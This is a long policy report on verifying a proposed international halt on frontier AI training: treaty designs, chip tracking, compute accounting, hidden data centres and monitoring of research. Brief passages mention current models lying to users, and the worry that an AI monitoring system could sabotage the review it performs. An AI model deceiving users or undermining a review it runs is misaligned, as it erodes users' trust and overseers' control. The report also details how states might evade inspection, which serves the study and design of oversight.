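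MIRI's proposed ban on research into more efficient training would, if it worked, let the cap stay where it was for much longer.

### Why not limit capability directly

Inspectors can calculate how much compute a training run will use before it begins, and a rival government's inspectors should get the same answer. But compute only partly determines how capable a model is. Better data can make one model much more capable than another of the same size. Users can also get more out of a finished model by finding better prompts or letting it work longer, neither of which counts as training under MIRI's draft.

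Nobody knows how much computation makes a model dangerous, so the proposed thresholds for regulation vary. In the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, they range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference.

MIRI would prefer a limit on capability, which would address the danger itself. But developers learn what a model can do only after training it, and even then their tests are unreliable. Small changes in the wording of a prompt can change the results considerably, and testers cannot anticipate every way a model might cause harm. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, accepts that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

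Even an accurate score can be hard to interpret. Righetti, cited by Scholefield and colleagues, argues that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. For example, a model that answers difficult biology questions may be unable to help a novice make a weapon. Righetti suggests tests that would persuade a sceptical policymaker, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts can do more with the model's help. Such a trial would give much stronger evidence, but it takes time and can begin only once the model exists.

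Compute and tests work well together in ordinary regulation, where regulators can use compute to decide which models to examine and test results to decide what the developer may do next. A halt cannot rely on testing trained models, because it is meant to prevent anyone from training a dangerous model at all. MIRI therefore has to set its compute limit low enough to account for not knowing in advance which models would be dangerous, and so would forbid many that would have turned out to be harmless.

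### Four other designs

Two years before MIRI's draft, Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty with two compute thresholds in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023). The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues recommend, would require audits of models above a threshold and stop only those that fail. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the U.S. Congress on 23 September 2026, combines a ban based on capability with a pause based on compute. A speed limit on using new models to build their successors is a different approach, and it has no agreed text.

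| Design | What it limits | Who decides | What stays legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | Training above 10^24 FLOP; post-training above 10^23 | A technical body, subject to American and Chinese vetoes | Existing models, small training runs and approved medium-sized ones |
| Global compute cap | Developing, possessing or using systems above 10^24 FLOP; human-level AI of any size | Governments at a yearly conference, later an international agency | Systems below 10^24 FLOP, with safeguards required above 10^21 |
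| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Models above a threshold whose risk auditors find unacceptable | AI safety institutes | Any model that passes its audits |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence permanently; development of systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, until rules exist | A new U.S. Department of Artificial Intelligence | Smaller systems without banned traits; later, advanced systems the department approves |

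Miotti and Wasil's cap uses the same figure as MIRI's draft but is much stricter because it covers possession and use, so frontier models that people now rely on every day would become illegal. Their treaty defines FLOP as 32-bit operations. Developers now train largely with shorter 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so a company could argue that most of its computation does not count. MIRI's draft prevents this by counting operations in whatever format the developer uses, or their 16-bit equivalent if that is higher.

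In a companion paper, *Taking control* (2023), Miotti and Wasil propose that the United States and Britain adopt national caps first and that an international body called MAGIC later enforce a global one. According to Scholefield and colleagues, MAGIC would also be the only organisation allowed to build models above the cap. Research could then continue under joint control if rival governments could agree on who would run the world's most powerful AI project. Scholefield and colleagues' own treaty has no such exemption for an international laboratory.

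The proposed Conditional AI Safety Treaty would disrupt the industry least. Government AI safety institutes would set the threshold and examine models during development, with access to their inner workings. If the institutes judged a model's risk unacceptable, they would have states pause it. Accredited private auditors could check the developer's security and management. Ideally, the treaty would also cover military models.

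The main weakness of Scholefield and colleagues' proposal is that it leaves unclear what happens when an institute is unsure. It wants institutes to be convinced that a model's risk is acceptable, but requires a pause only when an institute determines that the risk is unacceptable. The tests are so unreliable that an institute will often be unable to reach either conclusion. If development can continue in those cases, the treaty will rarely stop anything. If development has to pause, the treaty will come close to a general halt. Institutes may also be able to examine only models made in their own countries. China would then have to trust an American institute's verdict on an American company, and the United States would have to trust a Chinese institute's verdict on a Chinese company.

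The Sanders-Casar bill would bind only the United States, although it would direct the government to seek international agreements. Stan (2026) reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill defines superintelligence as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors' earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, had a broader definition. It covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and those that someone could easily modify to do so. Some people would say the best models of 2026 already meet that description. Under the later wording, a court would still have to decide whether "human" performance means that of an average person or of the best expert.

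Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence would immediately pause advanced AI until a new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then have to submit their plans before development and get approval before public release. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

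The most contested part of the bill concerns "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would ban systems that display such traits, which include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the banned traits. The objection is strong for deception, since current models sometimes lie to their users. A ban on any system capable of deception could outlaw most chatbots, including ones far too small to come under the pause.

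Stan describes self-modification more mildly, as a warning sign. Treating all the traits this way would make the bill far more workable, because a warning sign can prompt an investigation without making a product illegal. If Congress wanted an outright ban, it would need to specify how much deception or help with weapons is too much, and how to test for it.

A speed limit, the approach Amodei favours, would restrict what companies do with a model after training it. They might have to wait a fixed period or complete a safety review before using a new model in research on the next one. This would address recursive self-improvement more directly than a cap on training would. Companies could still train and sell large models, so ordinary users would lose little.

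The rule would be hard to define and to check. Claude already writes most of the code in Anthropic's main codebase, so a regulator would have to separate research on the next model from routine programming. Restricting only the newest model might achieve little, because researchers can switch to other models, as OpenAI's did when the company restricted Astra in August. Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to check whether someone is training a new model than whether an existing one is doing AI research. To enforce a speed limit, inspectors would have to know what a company's agents were working on, which they could not learn by counting its chips.

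## Checking compliance by tracking chips and what they run

Inspectors cannot check what a chip computes until they know where it is, so most plans for verification begin by tracking chips. Three studies lay out the methods. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reviews the literature, examines how a state might cheat, and uses interviews with 18 experts to look for errors and omissions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) is a catalogue of methods compiled for MIRI. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues), an Oxford-led study, examines which agreements states could verify now and which they could verify after five years of serious effort. The three studies broadly agree, but they share some authors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement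 among three separate teams would be.

Baker and colleagues list four claims that inspectors must confirm: the developer did the computing it declared, the declared computing followed the rules, its declared data centres did no other large-scale computing, and it has no large undeclared data centres. Anyone trying to cheat will exploit whichever claim is hardest to check, so the system is about as strong as its weakest check.

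### From the factory to the data centre

Nvidia designs most AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, ASML in the Netherlands is the only supplier of a machine needed to make them, and two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips use. Scher and colleagues propose monitoring the plants in this supply chain and following each chip through packaging, testing and assembly. Inspectors could tell AI chips from phone chips by their large memory and specialised arithmetic units, and could count the chips leaving each factory. They would miss chips made at undeclared plants. China is building its own supply chain, so monitoring would need cooperation from Beijing as well as from Taiwan, the Netherlands and the United States. Taiwan could take part without signing the treaty. It does not belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets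 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its nuclear sites under an arrangement with the United States.

Next, under MIRI's draft, each government registers the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips in every covered cluster, and updates the register at least every 90 days. Owners must give 14 days' notice before moving chips and wait for approval. A broken chip counts as working until inspectors certify its destruction. Inspectors can compare the register with the sales records of chipmakers and server manufacturers, if those companies cooperate.

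Sales records show a chip's first buyer, who may no longer have it. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with illegally transferring $2.5 billion worth of servers and AI technology to China, according to Sputnik (2026), a Russian state outlet drawing on an NBC report. A register of only new chips would miss chips that have already been smuggled, so MIRI wants governments to trace existing chips too.

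Inspectors can confirm a chip's location by visiting, counting the chips and leaving cameras behind. Scher and Thiergart think this could start immediately if governments allowed it. The alternative is a remote check. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply takes *t* seconds, the chip's distance *d* from the server can be at most

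*d* = 300,000 km per second × *t* / 2.

A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip no more than 1,500 km from the server. Delays on the line can only make a chip seem farther away than it is, and several servers in different places can narrow down the area. The check needs no visit and reveals only a rough location. However, someone who extracted the chip's key could send replies from another place. Scher and Thiergart expect that chips will need better protection against tampering before states can rely on this method.

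Once the chip is in a declared data centre, inspectors can compare its serial number with the register, look for rooms missing from the building plans, and install seals and cameras that show signs of tampering. The IAEA already uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities. The data centre's owner and the host government must let the inspectors in. These checks show that the chip is present and switched on, but not whether it is answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model.

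### Repeating parts of a training run

Baker and colleagues propose that companies declare the code, data and resulting models for all large-scale computing, so that inspectors can learn what the chips did. Inspectors could test a declaration by repeating short, randomly chosen stretches of the work, since repeating a whole frontier run would cost far too much. *SciCheck* (2026) sets out a procedure for doing this.

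The developer divides the training run into segments of, for example, 100 steps, each a small adjustment to the model's weights (its internal numbers). At the start of each segment it saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model and everything else needed to resume training from that point. It also records which data the segment used and what the weights were at the end. At regular intervals it enters a hash of these records in a shared ledger. A hash is a short code that would change if anyone altered the records, so the developer cannot rewrite them later without being found out.

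A random draw that neither side could have predicted picks the segments to check only at this point. The inspector loads the checkpoint for each chosen segment, runs the same steps on the same data, and compares the result with the developer's record. The developer can delete the records of the other segments, which saves a lot of storage.

Even an honest developer's results will not match exactly when a segment is repeated, because small variations in how chips carry out the arithmetic add up. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out that a difference between the hashes of the original and repeated results therefore proves nothing. *SciCheck* instead measures the distance between the two sets of weights relative to how far the weights moved during the segment. If they moved by 100 units, normal variation is a plausible explanation for a difference of one unit between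 the results, but not for a difference of 80.

A small sample can expose a large fraud. If a developer has faked a fraction *f* of the segments and the inspector checks *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one fake is about

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

If 5% of a run's segments are faked, 60 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one. In a run of 10,000 segments, those checks repeat only 0.6% of the work. But if only one of the 10,000 segments is faked, 60 checks have a 0.6% chance of finding it.

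Even a few fake segments matter, because a developer might join pieces of different training runs and present them as a single run, with errors only where the pieces meet. Baker and colleagues therefore propose testing every segment with checks that need little computation, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights. They would also require random starting weights and a random order of data, to make records harder to invent. Researchers have tested these defences only in limited experiments. Reinforcement learning is harder to check because the model produces much of its training data as it goes, so nobody can fix the order in advance.

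### Accounting for the remaining computing time

Inspectors can confirm that a declared run took place by repeating segments of it, but this does not show that the chips did nothing else. To check for undeclared work, Baker and colleagues propose compute accounting, in which inspectors estimate how much computing a site did in total and subtract the declared work.

Suppose a site runs 10,000 H100s for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and declares 9 × 10^24 FLOP of work, mostly answering users' questions. If the chips ran at 40% of their maximum speed, this work took 6.25 million chip-hours. The other 950,000 chip-hours are unaccounted for, and would be enough for a training run of about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which MIRI's draft forbids. But if the chips ran at 35%, the same work took about 7.1 million chip-hours, and almost none are unaccounted for. An inspector would therefore have to be able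 to tell 35% from 40% to know whether the site was hiding a banned run.

Actual efficiency ranges from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the task, the hardware and the software. Power meters can help because chips draw more power when they are busy, and different tasks produce different patterns of use that inspectors could compare with the declared work. But the amount of computing done per unit of energy also depends on the number format and the cooling, and Baker and colleagues know of no complete method for calculating that amount. A few ordinary meters can measure a whole building's power, but precise accounting might require a sensor for each of millions of chips.

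Baker and colleagues designed their methods to catch violations that use thousands of chips for several months. Checking MIRI's limits requires much greater precision. On Scher and colleagues' figures, a site with 100,000 H100s could break the main training ban in 12 days using 1,000 of them, or one per cent.

Restricting the network would avoid some of this difficulty. Chips training a model together must constantly exchange large updates, but a model answering questions only needs to receive and send text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones to anything outside it. Each group could still serve users, but the groups could not efficiently train a model together. Inspectors would need access to the equipment but not to the company's code, and existing technology would need only minor changes.

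This is probably the most practical near-term way to limit what a known site can do, but it would not fully enforce MIRI's ban. A group of 128 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP by itself in about three months. Smaller groups would take longer and have too little memory for the largest models. Researchers may also find better ways to train over slow connections, which is one reason MIRI wants to ban that research.

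Inspectors could also install network taps, devices that record the data passing between servers. At 100 gigabytes a second, the traffic through one tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so the taps would have to record random samples. Nobody yet knows how to confirm from such samples that a cluster ran only the declared program. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to fingerprint everything that enters or leaves a cluster, which would give inspectors evidence to compare with a declaration. They would need other methods to decide whether the work was allowed and to find undeclared chips.

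If inspectors cannot establish what a group of chips is doing, MIRI's draft requires the owner to switch them off. It is much easier to verify that a chip is off than to verify how someone is using it.

### Protecting secrets during inspection

A company's code, data and checkpoints contain most of what makes its models valuable, and it will not want a rival country's inspectors to copy them. Baker and colleagues suggest a trusted cluster, a small computing facility that both sides help secure. If American inspectors were checking a Chinese company, they would supply the chips and make sure nobody had tampered with them. Chinese guards would control the surrounding room, block radio signals and search people as they left. The company's files would go in, the inspectors' tests would run, and only a short answer such as "pass" or "fail" would come out. Harack and colleagues propose combining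 a data centre of this kind with simple verification devices at the sites under inspection.

The host country might suspect those devices were spying equipment. To reassure it, governments could agree on one simple, open design, let the host take apart a random sample, and keep the devices off the internet. Inspectors would read them on site under escort, as IAEA inspectors do.

Newer AI chips can protect data without a separate facility. In confidential computing, the chip keeps each side's data encrypted and lets only an approved program use it. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety tests of this kind with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough for use between hostile states. Individual researchers with small budgets have broken the security features of leading companies' hardware, and manufacturers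 often cannot repair a hardware flaw in chips already sold. Replacing four million H100s instead would cost about $120 billion.

Military and intelligence sites are the hardest to check. MIRI would allow more automated monitoring there and less access for foreign inspectors. Governments might accept this more readily, but a government that wanted to break the agreement could put a forbidden project at one of those sites.

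### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues group the main methods into six layers. If fully developed, each could in principle verify compliance by itself, so a cheater would have to evade all six.

| Layer | How it works | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep signed records of their own activity | Some features exist but are probably not secure enough; owners may have to replace chips |
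| Network taps | Separate devices record data passing between chips | Nobody has solved the analysis; the strongest version needs redesigned hardware |
| Power and other sensors | Inspectors compare physical measurements with declared work and repeat parts of it | Sensors, trusted clusters and methods of analysis need development |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees get safe ways to report violations, and reasons to do so | Ready to use, but effectiveness is unclear |
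| Interviews | Inspectors question employees about declared work | Ready to use, but depends on how well people can lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies use human sources, intercepted communications and hacking | In use already, but other countries may struggle to check the findings |

Some of these layers could fail together. Network taps and power sensors both need trusted computers to analyse their data, so a flaw in those computers could undermine both. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and human intelligence work less well if only a few people know about a violation. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 to Gemini. AI agents now do much of the work those contributors did, so a secret project may need fewer people.

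### Finding hidden data centres

Scher and colleagues calculate how quickly clusters of different sizes could exceed the 10^24 limit and judge which methods foreign inspectors could use to find those clusters. The power figures below assume 700 watts per H100 and leave out cooling and other equipment.

| Hidden H100s | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Power for chips | Most useful methods |
|---|---|---|---|
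| 100,000 | 3 hours | 70 megawatts | Satellites, electricity use, supply records, inspections, whistleblowers |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 7 megawatts | The same, plus monitoring of the black market |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 0.7 megawatts | Supply records, inspections, black-market monitoring, whistleblowers |
| 100 | 4 months | 70 kilowatts | Supply records, inspections, black-market monitoring, whistleblowers |
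| 16 | 2 years | 11 kilowatts | Supply records, black-market monitoring, whistleblowers |

A hidden cluster of 100 chips could therefore break MIRI's ban in four months, but it would not produce a frontier model with 2025 methods. Training with 10^26 FLOP in the same time would take about 10,000 chips, and inspectors have several good ways to find a site that large. If training methods kept improving threefold each year, about 1,100 chips could produce an equally capable model two years later. Satellites and electricity records would help much less in finding a cluster of that size.

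Sites with more than 10,000 H100s usually have large buildings, electrical substations and cooling systems that satellites can see, and they give off a lot of heat. MIRI also proposes inspecting aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which use similar amounts of electricity, in case someone has converted one into a data centre. But a thousand chips need less than a megawatt, which is no more than many ordinary industrial buildings use. A state could also build underground or spread its chips over several sites. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to train large models across distant data centres with little loss of efficiency. Partly for this reason, Scher and Thiergart would concentrate on tracking chips rather than looking for buildings.

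A hidden site still needs servers, cooling equipment, builders and technicians. Auditors can look for chips that left a factory but never reached a declared site, and for purchases that make little sense for the buyer. If the records point to a particular building, inspectors can ask to visit it. Intelligence agencies can search without the host government's permission.

Insiders may know things that no record shows. Governments could offer asylum or money to those who report violations. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines that result from their information, and awarded about $600 million in 2023. A hostile government might watch or punish anyone who approached the inspectors. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest sending employees to regular private meetings of equal length, so that nobody could tell who had reported a violation.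 They are unsure whether this would work against a state that used a small, loyal and closely watched team.

Smuggled chips make a secret project easier to start because they are already missing from official records. Even 100,000 H100s, the lower estimate, would be enough for a hundred clusters of 1,000. Many of these chips are probably in ordinary commercial use, and China could declare them if it joined a treaty. American officials would still have to decide whether to believe the total.

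### Technology and law in 2026

The US Congress has been considering chip tracking for a different purpose, to stop smuggling to China. Members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. The committee's text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the government up to a year after enactment to require security mechanisms for exported chips. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanisms, which could include location signals or on-site audits. In mid-November the bill was still under negotiation as a possible part of the annual defence bill, whose final text was due in December.

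The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment. Three companies that develop tracking technology have backed the bill, and Sputnik reported that their letter acknowledged they would profit from it.

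Rehman, who is not a lawyer, objects that the bill refers to "periodic" audits, so a company might know when inspectors were coming and move smuggled chips before they arrived. The objection is sound, because the wording permits surprise inspections but does not require them.

Even a strict version of the act would do only part of what a treaty requires. It would cover exported chips but not those in American data centres, and it would show where a chip was without showing what it computed. China would also be unlikely to accept a system that only the United States controlled.

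Tools for checking training are at an earlier stage. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a working prototype that signs a record of a training run so that others can detect later changes. It handles only classification and prediction tasks on tables and images, which are far simpler than training a frontier model. *OVIG* (2026) describes a method for customers who pay someone else to train a model. A committee repeats random parts of the training, and the contractor receives payment only if every part passes. The customer publishes the starting model, data and method beforehand, which a frontier company would be very reluctant to do. The customer also wants the check to work, whereas a state breaking a treaty would want it to fail and could control the chips, the code and the data.

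*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still classifies repeating training segments as a method that "requires R&D". It also found no prototype of a system that would require several parties to approve a training run before it could start.

### What governments would have to build

Harack and colleagues conclude that states cannot verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could within five years if they made a serious effort. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic and include rapid algorithmic progress and a need to inspect even very sensitive uses of AI.

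Scher and Thiergart also think most methods need years of work. They are more hopeful about adding a secure processor to each AI chip, inside an enclosure that would destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. They think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Scher and colleagues expect secure monitoring features built into the chips themselves to take two to five years to develop. Updating existing chips would take another year or two, but only if governments already knew where the chips were.

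Governments would need an inventory of existing chips, at least one computing facility that both the United States and China trusted, and enough meters or network devices for the world's large data centres. Researchers would have to show that they could check a frontier-scale run, including reinforcement learning, without exposing the developer's secrets. Baker and colleagues recommend having experts try to defeat each device before mass production. Funding has been small so far. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one leading group of verification devices, and expected a further $2–10 million for related hardware in 2025.

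An agreement that began before this work was finished would have to rely mainly on people. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors could live near the largest data centres, watch the equipment, restrict the networks and make sure chips they could not check stayed off. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. A similar arrangement could cover the largest AI sites fairly quickly if the United States and China admitted each other's inspectors. It would do little, however, to find a thousand smuggled chips in a warehouse.

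## Checking compliance when the limit is on research

Even if every chip in the world were registered, researchers could still find ways to train a more capable model with the same computation. MIRI's draft therefore restricts research as well as chips. Christiano also wants laboratories to pause work on better algorithms, and Amodei's speed limit would restrict how companies use new models in research.

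Even frequent cuts to a compute cap would not guard against every advance. Scher and colleagues worry that someone might find an alternative to deep learning, the method used to train today's models, which are large networks of adjustable numbers. If the alternative needed far fewer chips, a treaty that limited only computation would not cover it. They call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but see no other way to make a long halt work.

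### What MIRI would restrict

MIRI's draft covers research that makes general-purpose AI more capable and research that would make the treaty harder to verify, such as methods for training one model across many small, scattered sites. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) examines how governments could check such rules and notes that they might extend to the design of better AI chips. Governments would ban some of this work and allow the rest under monitoring. Existing models and AI for particular purposes would stay legal, but OpenAI and Anthropic would have to stop trying to build better general-purpose models. Scher and colleagues hope the rules would have almost no effect on science outside AI.

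The boundary is hard to draw because one method can have many uses. An engineer who finds a faster way to train a model that reads medical scans may also have found a faster way to train a chatbot. Safety research raises the same problem. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training, came largely from safety researchers and then helped turn language models into popular products. A ban would have had to either stop this useful safety work or let through an important commercial advance.

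Better training data also makes models more capable, and Scher expects governments to find it hard to define which improvements to forbid. A numerical rule would be easier to apply. For example, an agreement could cap computer code at 5% of a new model's training data to make the model worse at AI research, though this would probably also make it a worse programming assistant.

*Article IX* of the treaty text on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would give each government an agency to tell researchers what is forbidden and to punish violations. The agency would also run a secure system for reporting forbidden discoveries made by accident. A note to the article suggests that states might treat a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. With penalties that severe, a vague boundary would do a lot of harm, because cautious scientists would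 avoid lawful work near it.

### How much compute research needs

Scher concludes that research needing large experiments is easier to detect, but does not rank fields by how easily inspectors could check them. Much important work does not need large experiments. Scher cites a study by Peter Barnett, a colleague at MIRI, of the new methods behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these methods with less computing capacity than eight H100s provide, or with less than about 10^21 FLOP of total computation. Eight H100s can perform that much computation in under four days. Both figures are below the levels at which MIRI's draft requires registration or approval, so researchers could have done this work on chips that no inspector was monitoring.

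Engineers at leading companies report, however, that many ideas that work well in small tests do poorly in large ones, and the benefit of several of the most important past advances depended on the scale of training. A secret team with a few chips might therefore produce many ideas without knowing which were worth using. To find out, it would need larger tests, which inspectors would be more likely to notice. Nobody has publicly established how much a shortage of compute slows frontier research, so it is unclear how much this would hold the team back.

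### Twenty-eight mechanisms

Scher considers three kinds of violator: a state with a secret project, a known company that generally obeys the law, and academics or other researchers with few resources who may act from conviction. The catalogue groups 28 mechanisms by what they target. Within each group, Scher lists the most promising first, based on an informal judgement of their benefits and drawbacks.

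| Target | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Secret projects (8) | Whistleblowers; intelligence on known suspects; searches for unknown ones; interviews; international search warrants; leaders' public orders to comply; lie detection; sting operations |
| Declared organisations (12) | AI review of code; resident auditors; monitoring software on work devices; checks on chip-design tools; checks on chip factories; signed statements from employees; registration of research plans; review before publication; training for researchers; record-keeping; tests for unexplained gains in models' abilities; secure workplaces |
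| Declared chips (5) | Review of training methods; monitoring of users' requests and models' answers; review of training data; detection of forbidden experiments; limits on which models a chip can run |
| Spread of models and knowledge (3) | Preventing the development of models that can do AI research; stopping such models from spreading; protecting existing algorithms and data |

Five of the 28, including training for researchers and the whole last group, would make violations less likely but not reveal them. Signed statements would be cheap and easy to introduce, because a company would only need, say, five employees from different divisions to confirm that it is doing no forbidden research. Scher thinks the statements would be useless against a highly competent cheat.

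### Informants, interviews and searches

Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies are probably the most effective means of finding a secret project. Informants would need an anonymous way to report and protection from retaliation, as well as rewards and offers of asylum. Scher also wants world leaders to declare publicly that joining a secret project is a serious offence even if a superior orders it. The director of the CIA set a precedent in 1973 by ordering all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter.

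Whistleblowing intrudes little on people who obey the rules, and it can expose a site that inspectors have never heard of. But it depends on how many people know about the violation. Suppose each insider has a 2% chance of reporting it and decides independently. The chance that at least one of *n* insiders reports is then

1 − 0.98^*n*,

which is about 98% for a team of 200 but only 18% for a team of ten.

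Interviews reach people who would never come forward by themselves. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. Under an AI agreement, inspectors would ask researchers whether they had done forbidden work since the ban began. Estimates of how many people they would need to interview range from thousands, counting only technical staff at frontier companies, to tens of millions, counting every software engineer. Scher considers tens of thousands reasonable. That number seems manageable, since an interviewer who saw four people a day for 200 days a year could question 800, and 40 interviewers could question 32,000.

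Getting honest answers would be much harder. Scher suggests that the researcher's own country might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct by the interviewers, but few people would expose a secret state project in front of that state's officials. Polygraphs would not solve this, because scientists have not established that polygraph screening is reliable. At most, a suspicious result could justify further investigation.

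Searches can produce better evidence. Researchers benefit from recording their ideas and experiments, so even a secret project is likely to leave files. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve each warrant. This would make it harder for a government to protect its own project, or for a rival to search wherever it liked. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand an inspection of any site in another member state at short notice, and the host cannot refuse. No member has used this right, so a similar clause in an AI treaty might also go unused. Searching offices and personal computers is highly intrusive, and inspectors need some idea of where to look, so searches are better for following up a suspicion than for routine checks.

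### Monitoring experiments and staff

Scher prefers automated monitoring for companies that inspectors already know about. An AI system would read a company's code, experiment logs and research documents and alert inspectors only if something looked forbidden. It could cover thousands of researchers while revealing little about their lawful work. But inspectors would have to confirm that the company submitted everything and that nobody had tricked the system. They would also have to trust the system not to sabotage the review, even though the treaty exists because people cannot yet rely on AI systems to behave.

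Inspectors could also look for unfamiliar methods in training runs at registered data centres. A hidden team might discover a better algorithm on a few chips but need thousands to use it fully. If the team tried to run it at a registered site, inspectors could notice that the method was new. This would make secret research less useful to anyone without a large hidden data centre.

A stricter option is to scan all prompts to AI models and all responses for signs of forbidden research. AI companies already scan for some prohibited uses, and Scher expects adding AI research to the list to be fairly easy. Proving to foreign inspectors that the scan missed nothing would be much harder. The scanning would also expose ordinary users' private conversations to a system built for an international inspectorate, even if people read only the suspicious ones.

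*Article IX* would let inspectors track the employment and whereabouts of anyone who has worked on restricted topics or now works in a related field. For example, if several leading researchers left their jobs and moved to the same city, inspectors might ask why. Scher suggests adding monitoring software to work devices and, if that is not enough, using secure buildings where researchers cannot bring their phones. These measures would restrict personal freedom more than most of the other measures, because they would apply to people who had broken no rule, including some whose work was legal when they did it.

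Governments could also review papers before publication. American law already treats the design of nuclear weapons as secret by default, and lets the government block publication of patent applications that affect national security. Such a system would be a much bigger change for AI researchers than it was for nuclear scientists, since many AI researchers publish their code.

Researchers are easiest to track if only a few have the skills that matter. In a 2025 interview that *Article IX* cites, David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab, said there were fewer than 150 people he would give the computing budget for a frontier model. Intelligence agencies could follow that many. Over a long halt, though, the number would grow as new people learned the skills.

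The law itself would deter many researchers and investors. Scher guesses that frontier research would fall to 1–10% of its previous level if governments made it a crime and enforced the ban credibly. If 30,000 people had worked on it before, the remaining effort would equal the work of 300 to 3,000 people. Even the lower figure is twice Luan's 150, although people working illegally would find it harder to cooperate or run large experiments.

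### Evaluators inside companies

Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access like an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that they can watch models develop during training, follow the decisions behind them and talk directly to staff. This lets them check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught problems like the July attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deception, hopes to become an embedded evaluator itself, but the argument is sound, because someone who checks only finished products will not see what a company does with its internal models.

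Amodei compares Anthropic's evaluators to bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. The evaluators have similar access but not the same authority. Bank supervisors work for a public body that can order a bank to change what it does, while the evaluators work for outside organisations and can criticise Anthropic but not give it orders.

Outside evaluators have quickly become more independent. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it, though Anthropic did neither. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Six METR staff got company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six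 METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic can still require some redactions. But it cannot veto their conclusions, Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

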